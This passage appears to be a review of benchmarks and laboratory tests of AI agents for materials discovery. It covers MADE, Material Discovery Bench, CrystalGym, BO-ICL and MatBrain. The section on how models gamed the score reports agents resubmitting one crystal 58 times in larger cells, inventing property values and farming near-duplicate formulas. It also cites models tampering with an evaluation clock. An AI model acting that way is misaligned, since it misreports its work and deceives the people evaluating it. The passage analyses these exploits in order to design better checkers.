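Surprisingly, the agent had a higher success rate without the MLIP scorer, by about 2.7 standard errors. The same surrogate that made the fixed pipeline strong seems to have hurt the agent's performance. Without the scorer, the agent also made more finds than the ranking pipeline, which is the best evidence for the agent in MADE. However, the team tried several versions of the agent, so some of this version's lead may be due to chance.

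Without a generator, GPT-5.1 wrote every structure itself and still succeeded on 32% of queries, compared with 19% for Chemeleon given random compositions. Its finds were less varied, covering 6.6 formulas instead of 10.6.

Most of the other changes made no measurable difference. The paper reports that performance grows with the number of reasoning steps and falls without structural information, but the success rates in the table support neither claim. If the agent does as well with a history of five results as with 20, it may be relying mainly on what it already knew. But it also sees a list of the stable materials on the current hull, so its best finds stay visible after they drop out of the history. A run with the energies shuffled, as in the gene experiments of Gupta and colleagues, would show whether the agent uses the results.

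GPT-5.4 Nano has the highest acceleration factor of the four models but made about a third fewer discoveries than GPT-5.1, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on that factor alone.

### What the baseline and the oracle leave open

All the factors above are relative to MADE's weak random generator, and would probably be lower against a stronger baseline such as Szymanski and Bartel's element swaps. Qin and colleagues beat a language-model agent by making random edits to molecules, and the random edits stayed ahead across three random seeds and with different kinds of edit.

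A second concern is that the parts of MADE share training data. Chemeleon was trained on the same Materials Project crystals that form the starting set, and Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their generators and MLIPs inherit common biases. When a generator proposes crystals similar to familiar ones, the surrogate and the oracle tend to agree, so searches may look easier than they would with experiments. The discoveries are based on Orb-v3 predictions, and nobody checked them with DFT.

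A third problem is that models may recall known compounds. The benchmark requires every part of a search to learn only from the starting materials, so that a method can't score by remembering a known compound that the starting set lacks. GPT-5.1 can't satisfy this rule because it was trained on a large body of text that presumably includes crystallography papers. The team gives the same warning about OMatG and MatterGen, which were trained on larger crystal databases. Checking the finds against a bigger reference set, such as LeMat-Bulk, would identify at least some of the recalled compounds.

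### How a search exploits errors in its surrogate

Picking the candidates that a surrogate rates best favors those whose errors make them look better than they are, as Faber and colleagues found with their elpasolites. Suppose a group of equally stable candidates have predictions with independent, normally distributed errors, centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 eV per atom. On average, the best-looking of ten will appear about 0.08 eV per atom more stable than it is, the best of 50 about 0.11 and the best of 1,000 about 0.16.

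A search with feedback can go further and move towards the mistakes. Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, recorded this in detail. They trained OMatG, which is not a language model, with a reward for crystals that an MLIP rated stable and that were new and varied. The generator exploited three versions of the reward in turn:

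- The first version paid more the further a crystal fell below the hull. The generator moved to a narrow family of lithium–oxygen compositions, which the MLIP wrongly placed far below.
- The team then capped the reward at the hull. The generator drifted to element combinations with few known compounds, where almost anything lies near the hull.
- The team withheld the reward wherever fewer than 12 reference phases lay near the hull. The generator began to repack pure elements, such as magnesium, into unfamiliar unit cells. These lie close to the hull and match nothing in the database, so they passed every test for a new metastable material and made up 53.5% of the successes.

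After the team penalised pure elements, 45.5% of the generator's structures were metastable, unique and novel, compared with 13.4% before training. The team checked 67 stability claims, all in systems with enough reference phases, and DFT matched the MLIP on 63. For another 21 crystals in poorly known systems, DFT gave similar energies but couldn't determine whether they were stable, because the DFT hull is missing the same competing phases as the MLIP hull.

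Some of the success in MADE's five-element systems may reflect missing competitors, because its starting hulls use only Materials Project crystals with small cells, and databases probably hold few compounds that combine, say, cadmium, lithium, neodymium, titanium and tungsten. MADE rebuilds the hull after each query, which helps a little because each find becomes a competitor for later ones. Prakash and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report how many reference phases each find was compared against, which would show how large the effect is. MADE's matcher would presumably also accept a repacked pure element.

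### Repairing the surrogate during the search

Average accuracy is the wrong target when improving the surrogate. In *Online Surrogate Repair*, Feng, Torr and Andreis (2026) tested this on 40 artificial problems with known answers. They gave a surrogate 32 extra measurements, chosen by different rules, and tracked its average error and its regret. Regret is how far the design the surrogate rates best falls short of the truly best design, as a share of the normal range of scores.

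| Rule for choosing the 32 measurements | Fall in regret | Fall in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest optimistic estimate | 0.424 | −0.0002 |
| Expected improvement | 0.409 | 0.0011 |
| Widest uncertainty | 0.063 | 0.0046 |
| Random | 0.052 | 0.0045 |

The rules that reduced average error the most did little to improve the search. Measuring the designs that looked best removed the false peaks but barely changed the average error.

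Feng and colleagues then applied the idea to MADE, with 30 systems, three runs per system and 300 proposals per run. MACE scores the proposals during the search, and all of them are saved in an archive. At 32 evenly spaced points, a program uses expected improvement to pick one archived crystal, evaluates it with Orb-v3 and adds the result to the surrogate's data.

Their control runs are also the newest MADE results for language models. In these runs, the agent receives an oracle result after each of its 300 proposals, as in the original benchmark.

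| Search method | Finds in 32 queries | Finds in 300 | Formulas among the 300-query finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4 | 36 | 35 |
| Agent on DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12 | 64 | 21 |
| Agent on GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 86 | 20 |
| Chemeleon with MLIP ranking, no language model | 26 | 134 | 124 |

The ranking pipeline, which uses no language model, made far more finds than either agent. Both agents also covered fewer formulas than random search, spending most of the longer budget on variants of about 20 compositions. The pipeline had only tied with GPT-5.1, and a difference in set-up may partly explain the wider gap. The pipeline succeeded on 82% of its first 32 queries here but on only 39% of 50 in the original paper, while random search scored about 12% in both.

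The paper's main result is that repair needs 84% to 90% fewer oracle queries for the same number of finds. I think this overstates the saving, because the team counted the finds by running the oracle on all 300 proposals afterwards and left those runs out of the budget. If a laboratory used a language-model agent and had only the 32 results, fewer than one in five of the 300 crystals on its list would be good, and it would not know which ones.

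The best crystal the oracle confirmed during the search is a fairer measure. After 32 queries, the GPT-5.6 Luna agent's best crystal was on average about 0.034 eV per atom below the starting hull with repair and 0.005 above it without. This gain is real, but it took 300 proposals instead of 32 and about $2.02 in model charges instead of $0.16. Repair made no difference to the ranking pipeline's best crystal.

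A smaller experiment, with 100 proposals and ten oracle queries, included a surrogate that never changed. The best crystal found with it was about 0.05 eV per atom worse than the best found with repair, a gap of more than three standard errors. When an agent searches for a long time against a fixed surrogate, the surrogate's errors make the results worse.

### Other environments, including one with DFT

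Two other public environments put a search method in a loop but test different skills.

| | MADE | SciVerseGym | CrystalGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the method chooses | A whole crystal | One edit to the current crystal | An element for each site of a cubic crystal |
| Oracle | Orb-v3 | Any MLIP or other calculator | DFT |
| Goal | Many new crystals near the hull | A weighted reward | A target density, stiffness or band gap |
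| Relaxation | Yes | Optional | No |
| Language-model results | Several models | None | One small model |

*SVGym (SciVerseGym)* (Cao, 2026) describes an interface and reports no benchmark scores. Each method starts from a known crystal and can replace an element, stretch the cell, or move, remove or insert an atom. The edits and validity rules are the same for all methods, so badly formatted files can't cause a language model to lose to Bayesian optimisation.

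Its default reward is easy to exploit. Stability has a weight of 0.8, and light elements and new formulas have 0.1 each. If the user hasn't supplied a hull, the stability part is zero and the reward comes entirely from the other two. The preference for light elements is meant as a proxy for abundance, but it favours beryllium, which is rare, over iron. A formula counts as new if it hasn't appeared in the current episode, even if it is a common mineral. Cao presents the reward as a reference that serious studies should replace.

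*CrystalGym* (Govindarajan, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) uses DFT as the oracle inside the loop. The program supplies one of seven cubic crystals with four to eight empty sites, and the method fills them one at a time from a list of 18 or 30 elements. DFT then calculates the property, and the reward depends on how close the result is to the target. Using DFT avoids an MLIP's errors, but it is practical only because the cells are small and nothing is relaxed. Calculating a density or band gap takes about 20 seconds, and a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) about 130. Many of the resulting crystals had positive formation energies, so they are unstable relative to the elements they are made of.

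An agent can still exploit a DFT oracle. More than 20% of the band-gap calculations failed, and each failure scored −1. A metal has a gap of zero, which scores about +0.29 when the target is 1.12 eV. One standard reinforcement-learning method learned to avoid failures, settled on zero-gap crystals and stopped improving. DFT also tends to underestimate band gaps, which made higher-scoring crystals rarer.

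The language-model test used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024 that the team trained first on known crystals and then on the DFT reward. It learned to match a target density for a single crystal after a few hundred attempts. With five crystals at once, it had learned nothing useful after 10,000 attempts, which took about 56 hours of DFT. Two methods without a language model succeeded on the same task. MADE's 50 queries are therefore too few for training on the reward, so a language model there can learn only from the record in its prompt.

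*Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) tests general-purpose coding agents without giving them a search loop. Their only special tool is a connection to a simulated laboratory, and two of the campaigns replay recorded measurements from Rohr and colleagues' catalysts and the coercivity data. This setup is closer to how a chemist might use such an agent, but when an agent fails, it is harder to tell which part was at fault.

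Running MADE with DFT would take much more computation than CrystalGym, because each candidate needs a full relaxation. At two hours per crystal, the 7,500 queries for a single method would take 15,000 hours. Using DFT to check a random sample of 100 finds from each method would take 200 hours per method, and would show whether the agent and the ranking pipeline still perform equally well when Orb-v3 is not the evaluator.

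## Tests with property targets, synthesis recipes and laboratory work

A crystal can count as a find in MADE and still be useless or impossible to make. In August 2026 the San Francisco start-up Discovered Materials published *Material Discovery Bench*, a test that covers both problems. The agent has to find new materials that have several target properties at once and write a recipe for making each one.

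### Insulators that carry heat

Computer chips lose much of their energy moving data between memory and processor. Stacking the two would shorten the distance, but the electrical insulators (dielectrics) between the layers conduct heat so poorly that the stack overheats. The benchmark therefore asks for a dielectric that conducts heat well. A submission passes if it meets all of these limits:

| Property | Limit | Purpose |
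|---|---|---|
| Thermal conductivity | Above 20 W/(m·K) | Carries heat out of the stack |
| Dielectric constant | Below 10 | Keeps neighbouring wires from disturbing each other |
| Young's modulus (resistance to stretching) | At least 20 GPa | Survives manufacturing |
| Shear modulus (resistance to sideways distortion) | At least 6 GPa | Survives manufacturing |
| Dynamic stability | Required | Keeps its structure when the atoms vibrate |

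In an insulator, the vibrations of the atoms carry most of the heat. Roughly, the thermal conductivity is

κ = ⅓ C v ℓ,

where C is the heat capacity per unit volume, v is the speed of the vibrations and ℓ is the average distance they travel before something scatters them. Light atoms with stiff bonds give a high v. Diamond conducts about 2,000 W/(m·K), while silica glass, the traditional insulator in chips, conducts about 1.4. Diamond's dielectric constant is about 5.7, so it passes every limit in the table, and so does aluminium nitride. The property targets are therefore not hard in themselves. What is hard is meeting them with something new that a factory could deposit as a thin film.

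A thin film also conducts less heat than the perfect crystal that simulations usually describe, because its surfaces and grain boundaries scatter the vibrations that carry heat. If the average distance ℓ that vibrations travel before scattering is 200 nanometres in the perfect crystal, and the film's grains are 20 nanometres across, the two limits combine as 1/ℓ = 1/200 + 1/20. This reduces ℓ to 18 nanometres and the conductivity to about a tenth. A material with a calculated value of 100 would reach only about 9, below the target of 20.

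The list has no limit on energy above the hull, so a submission can pass even if its energy is far above that of competing materials. Any solution to this problem has to come from the recipe.

### Seven models and their finds

Each run uses 30 to 100 million tokens, and the agent can submit many candidates during it. Discovered Materials reports the average number that passed.

| Model | Developer | Finds per run |
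|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 2.8 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 1.3 |

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which the leaderboard does not include.

The leaderboard also omits the number of runs and the spread between them, so most of the ranking is hard to judge. If finds turn up at random, the number per run varies by about the square root of its average. Separating 4.0 from 3.4 by two standard errors would then take about 80 runs of each model, while separating 4.0 from 1.3 would take three. The averages are consistent with as few as three to five runs per model (1.7 is 5/3, and 3.4 is 17/5), but also with more. GPT-5.6 Sol is probably better than GPT-5.6 Luna at this task, but the order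 of the top four could easily change.

Discovered Materials also announced that the models had found more than 500 previously unknown materials, which seems to be a looser count. Four of the models made 505 novel submissions in total, including 160 from Claude Fable 5. If all 160 had met every target, an average of 1.7 per run would imply 94 runs and at least 2.8 billion tokens. More likely, most of the 505 missed at least one target.

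According to EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026), a material counted as "previously unknown" if there was no record of anyone depositing it as a thin film under the specified manufacturing conditions. A compound that chemists have known for decades as a powder could therefore qualify. This rule suits a company that wants new films, but the results are not comparable with SUN rates.

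The leaderboard doesn't include random search or any program without a language model. Diamond and aluminium nitride already meet the targets, so an obvious baseline is a program that swaps elements in those two structures, runs the same property calculations and submits whatever passes. MADE's ranking pipeline, which uses no language model, tied with the agent on metals, so there is no reason to assume a simple program would do badly here.

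### Grading the recipes

A recipe for a thin film specifies the deposition method, the starting chemicals, the equipment and the reaction conditions. One laboratory attempt takes hours and often costs hundreds of dollars, so it makes sense to reject hopeless recipes before trying them. Specialists in thin-film deposition, from PhDs to professors, wrote a rubric for judging recipes. A language model compares each recipe with the rubric and gives one of three verdicts.

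| Model | Critically flawed, would not attempt | Could attempt, unlikely to succeed | Plausible, would attempt | Novel submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65 (81%) | 14 (18%) | 1 (1%) | 80 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 143 (88%) | 20 (12%) | 0 | 160 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 214 (96%) | 10 (4%) | 0 | 222 |
| Kimi K3 | 43 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 43 |

The verdicts slightly outnumber the novel submissions for Fable (163 to 160) and Opus (224 to 222), so the two columns must be counts of slightly different things.

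Only one of the roughly 500 materials had a plausible recipe, and it came from GPT-5.6 Sol. This is weak evidence about which model is best, because Sol made 80 of the 505 submissions and would have a 16% chance of producing the only plausible recipe even if all four models were equally likely to write one. The share of critically flawed recipes is better evidence. Sol's share is about three standard errors lower than Opus's but only about 1.3 lower than Fable's. The recipes are also not fully independent, because a model can reuse one recipe for several related materials.

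The most common fault was a recipe with no reasonable way to form the desired phase (the particular crystal structure). This is to be expected from a search that requires dynamic stability but not a low energy above the hull.

A pass rate of 1 in 500 could also mean that the grader is too strict. Discovered Materials reports that the human experts reviewed and calibrated the grader, and that its most common objection correlates with theirs, but gives no rate of agreement. A direct check would be to give the grader published recipes that have worked, such as those for aluminium nitride films, without naming their source. If it rejected half of them, the failure rates in the table would need a large correction. The same check on known materials exposed validity filters that were too strict.

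The opposite error is also possible, because a plausible recipe may not work. By 20 October 2026, the company was trying to make the one material that passed but had reported neither success nor a date for the next step, as EconoTimes noted. The company also says it has made and tested heat-conducting materials that match existing products. It has not said that these came from the benchmark, so they are not evidence that materials found in the benchmark can be made.

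### How the models gamed the score

Discovered Materials describes several ways models earned credit without making discoveries. In an early run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times. It described the crystal with larger and larger unit cells, and the novelty checker only tested whether the cell was unique. Claude Opus 5 did the same ten times in one run. If the repeats had counted, one material would have outscored an average GPT-5.6 Sol run by more than 14 to 1.

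The matching software that most evaluations use would have caught these copies, unless the agent had also moved an atom to hide the repetition. Relaxing each structure before matching would usually put the atom back.

A second pattern is harder to rule out. Fable also worked through a series of diamanes, which are diamond-like sheets a few atomic layers thick with hydrogen on both faces. A sheet with n carbon layers has the formula CₙH, so the series C₂H, C₃H, C₄H never ends. In its notes, the model valued each new formula at about 0.74 points and mentioned a recipe template it could reuse. These are different compounds, and a chemist might have good reason to compare several thicknesses, so a duplicate check should not reject them. But the series is one idea, and counting every member as a discovery rewards the agent for extending it. Giving less credit for each close relative, or counting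 families as well as formulas, would remove most of the incentive. Negishi and colleagues' graded distance between crystals is one way to decide what counts as a close relative.

In another run, Fable made 15 submissions in a row with an invented thermal conductivity, although the prompt called for measured values only (here, values from a calculation). A table in its notes lists 684 W/(m·K) for C2H and 658 for C4H, both from calculations, and 660 for C3H, with the remark that nobody had measured it. The 660 is so close to the calculated values that a check for unrealistic values would not catch it.

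According to the model's instructions, the grader would recalculate the thermal properties, so inventing a value should not make a failed candidate count as a discovery. But it lets the agent skip a computationally demanding calculation and leave it to the grader, and it puts false data into the record that the agent uses to choose its next candidate. The software could prevent this by copying the value from the calculation's log instead of letting the model type it in, and by rejecting any submission without a log.

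| Exploit | Weakness in the checker | Design that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| One material in ever larger cells | Compared cells as written | Relax, reduce to the smallest cell, then compare |
| An endless series of close relatives | Full credit for every new formula | Less credit for each relative |
| Invented property values | Accepted a number typed by the model | Copy values from the calculation log |
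| Many weak submissions | Extra submissions cost nothing | Fixed number of submissions |

Limiting submissions, as in the last row, would also weaken the other three exploits. When the number of submissions is fixed, as in MADE, every repeat wastes one. One run included 58 resubmissions, which suggests that *Material Discovery Bench* had no tight limit.

OpenAI's models gamed the score less, according to Discovered Materials, but tended to become confused during long runs. The review *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) compares this gaming with tests outside materials science by the evaluation group METR, in which models tampered with the clock function that the evaluation relied on. It attributes the problem to the gap between the fixed measures that developers train on and results in the laboratory. Laboratory tests would have caught the 58 copies, but fixing the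 checker is much cheaper than paying for the experiments.

The company has a financial interest in the results. Its press release of 11 August (Discovered Materials, 2026) announced the benchmark together with a $9 million funding round and called the benchmark the first of its kind for real semiconductor problems. The company also plans to patent candidate materials and license the technology to chipmakers (Entrepreneur India, *Discovered Materials Raises USD9 Mn Seed Round*, 2026), so a large number of finds helps its business. Its reporting of poor recipe results suggests candour, but those results also suit a firm that sells the expertise the models lack. The company has published the candidates, so other groups can check the calculations.

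### A catalyst search with real experiments

The laboratory can also be the oracle itself. Ramos and White's group at the University of Rochester and elsewhere had a language model guide a live search for catalysts, which Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning*, describe under the name BO-ICL. The reaction turns carbon dioxide and hydrogen into carbon monoxide and water. The search works as follows:

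1. The program writes each candidate as a short text that describes how to prepare the catalyst and how to test it.
2. To predict a candidate's yield, it finds the five most relevant procedures among those already tested and puts them, with their results, into the prompt.
3. The language model predicts the yield. The spread of its possible answers, multiplied by a calibration factor, serves as the uncertainty.
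4. An acquisition function chooses the next experiment.
5. The chemists run the experiment and add the result to the record.

The language model therefore replaces the Gaussian process in Bayesian optimisation, and the rest of the method stays the same.

The team first tested BO-ICL on tables of known results. It reached the top 1% of candidates in fewer than 30 experiments on average, compared with about 100 for random choice. It also matched or beat a Gaussian process. That baseline received each procedure as a list of numbers that a language model computed from the text, and Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussian processes do not always suit such input. A Gaussian process that used the metals and temperatures directly might have done better. In a separate test of prediction alone, kernel ridge regression, a simpler statistical method, correlated better with the true yields than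 any of the language models, but the team left it out of the searches because it gives no uncertainty estimates.

In the live experiments, BO-ICL took at most 6 iterations to come close to the thermodynamic limit on yield with a pool of 3,700 candidates, and at most 10 with a pool of 360,000. This is a clear success, because no catalyst can exceed that limit under the same conditions.

The number of random draws needed to find a good candidate depends on the share of good candidates and hardly at all on the size of the pool, so the large pools are less impressive than they sound. If 1% of the candidates are good, finding one takes an average of 97 draws in the smaller pool and 100 in the larger one. The actual share is unknown because the chemists tested only a few candidates. The table shows how much the share matters, assuming each iteration is one experiment.

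| Share of good candidates in the pool | Random choice finds one within 6 draws | Within 10 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 10% |
| 10% | 47% | 65% |
| 30% | 88% | 97% |

Each candidate includes reaction conditions as well as a catalyst, so a search could also improve its results by choosing better conditions for an ordinary catalyst. Testing 30 randomly chosen candidates would resolve most of this uncertainty. If none came near the ceiling, the share of good candidates would probably be below 10%, and success within 6 and 10 iterations would be hard to attribute to luck.

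### From 30,000 structures to one compound

MatBrain, an agent from the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, went from a broad question to a compound in the laboratory. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work on 10 September 2026. The April preprint, *A collaborative agent with two lightweight synergistic models for autonomous crystal materials* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes two fairly small models that work together. Mat-R1, with 30 billion parameters, interprets results and chooses the next step. Mat-T1, with 14 billion, calls databases, crystal generators and simulation software.

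The task was to find a catalyst that makes ammonia from nitrogen. The agent proposed compounds of vanadium and sulphur with iron, cobalt or nickel, because some bacteria make ammonia with enzymes that contain vanadium. The generator MatterGen then produced 30,000 structures. Removing duplicates and structures with wrong compositions, implausible charges or overlapping atoms left 10,128, of which 42 were within the limit of 0.025 eV per atom above the hull. Databases already contained four of those. A researcher chose one of the remaining 38, CoV4S8, and the team made it with a recipe written by MatBrain.

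The compound works as a catalyst, but not very well yet. At best, 4.3% of the electric current went into making ammonia. The highest reported yield was 34.6 micrograms per hour per milligram of catalyst, but the mass of catalyst on the electrode is unclear. According to the preprint, the team applied 100 microlitres of ink containing 10 milligrams of catalyst per millilitre, which comes to 1 milligram. The yield calculation, however, uses 0.1 milligrams. If 1 milligram is right, the yield is a tenth of the reported value.

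Ammonia is also a common contaminant, and the two-hour test, with 0.1 milligram of catalyst, would have produced only about 7 micrograms of it. Running the experiment under argon instead of nitrogen gave almost no ammonia, which is good evidence that the ammonia comes from the nitrogen gas. The preprint does not describe the strongest control, a repeat with the heavier isotope nitrogen-15.

Shi and colleagues report that the agent finished the computational part in 48 hours, about 100 times faster than traditional research. That implies 200 days for the traditional route, which nobody measured. Most of the 48 hours also went into steps that an ordinary script could run. The language models' own contributions were few:

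- They proposed the vanadium–sulphur family, which may have been a good idea. The study didn't try any other family for comparison.
- Mat-R1 set the tolerances for removing duplicates. The paper describes these as optimised, but they are the default settings of the standard software.
- Mat-R1 chose the hull limit of 0.025 eV per atom. The energies came from CHGNet, which was too low by at least that much on average in the sample that Schlesinger and colleagues checked.
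- It also set a limit of 2.0 eV on the band gap, which excluded none of the 42 candidates.
- They wrote the recipe, which worked.

None of the steps calculated how well a candidate would make ammonia. The experiment therefore confirms that the compound exists and has some activity, but it does not test a prediction of that activity.

The press mostly reported another result. Xinhua's *Chinese researchers unveil lightweight dual-model AI agent for materials research* (2026) gives MatBrain a 66% advantage in accuracy over large models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The reference values for the energy predictions come from the Materials Project, which MatBrain's tools can query, so some of its accuracy may come from looking up the answers. Looking up known values is sensible for a research assistant, but it doesn't help with a material that is not in the database.

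Mat-T1's training has a similar weakness. Its reward was

R = 0.1 R_turns + 0.3 R_think + 0.25 R_format + 0.35 R_syntax.

The four terms reward using tools over several rounds, writing long reasoning, keeping to the format and making valid tool calls, and none depends on whether the answer is right. Shi and colleagues correctly argue that this stops the model from earning rewards with memorised answers. It also means that four valid but pointless tool calls with enough text around them would earn nearly full marks. During training, the average session length rose from about 12,000 to 19,000 tokens.

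This team also has commercial ties. In the Chinese newspaper report *判断更准成本更低！深圳团队首发能辅助材料科学研究的智能体*, 伍 (2026) mentions a patent on the two-model method, a company that grew out of the institute and uses the technology, and a partnership with a phosphate producer.

In a third case, researchers in Seoul used language models only to extract data from 448 papers, according to בליזובסקי (2026), *בינה מלאכותית סרקה 150 מיליון הרכבי חומרים*, a report on a Hebrew science site. The team then used physical rules and machine-learning models to narrow about 150 million possible ceramics to 37. They made two of these, and both kept a high dielectric constant at high temperatures, which could make them useful in capacitors for electric cars.

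### What a laboratory success is worth

At the 2026 World Laureates Forum, Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on graphene, said that AI had been very active in materials discovery for five or six years but that he had seen no major breakthrough. *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗？* (冀, 2026), a newspaper article from 4 December, reports his remark and quotes other sceptics. One of them, the chemist Jürgen Caro, points out that researchers already know more than 100,000 metal–organic frameworks, a family of porous crystals, and that the real need is to keep the existing ones stable in damp or impure conditions.

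Novoselov's point fairly describes the published record, in which most laboratory cases involve one or two compounds, but it is weaker evidence that the methods don't work. The same article gives 10 to 20 years as the usual time from discovery to practical use, so a good method introduced five years ago would probably not have changed an industry yet. He was also speaking about AI in general, and language-model agents have been in use for only part of that time.

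A better test is whether an agent's candidates succeed more often than a simpler method's, but none of the laboratory cases above made that comparison. MatBrain succeeded in its only attempt, which is compatible with a wide range of success rates. Candidates that didn't come from a language model have succeeded at rates from 9% (Di Gianluca and colleagues) to 63% (A-Lab), depending on what counted as success and how the laboratory worked.

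In a matched comparison, the agent and a baseline, such as element swaps ranked by the same MLIP, would submit the same number of compounds. Chemists who don't know which method proposed which compound would try to make them with the same equipment and the same number of attempts, and would report the failures too. If the agent's compounds succeed 30% of the time and the baseline's 10%, the experiment needs about 62 compounds from each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A laboratory working at A-Lab's pace could finish in a little over five weeks.
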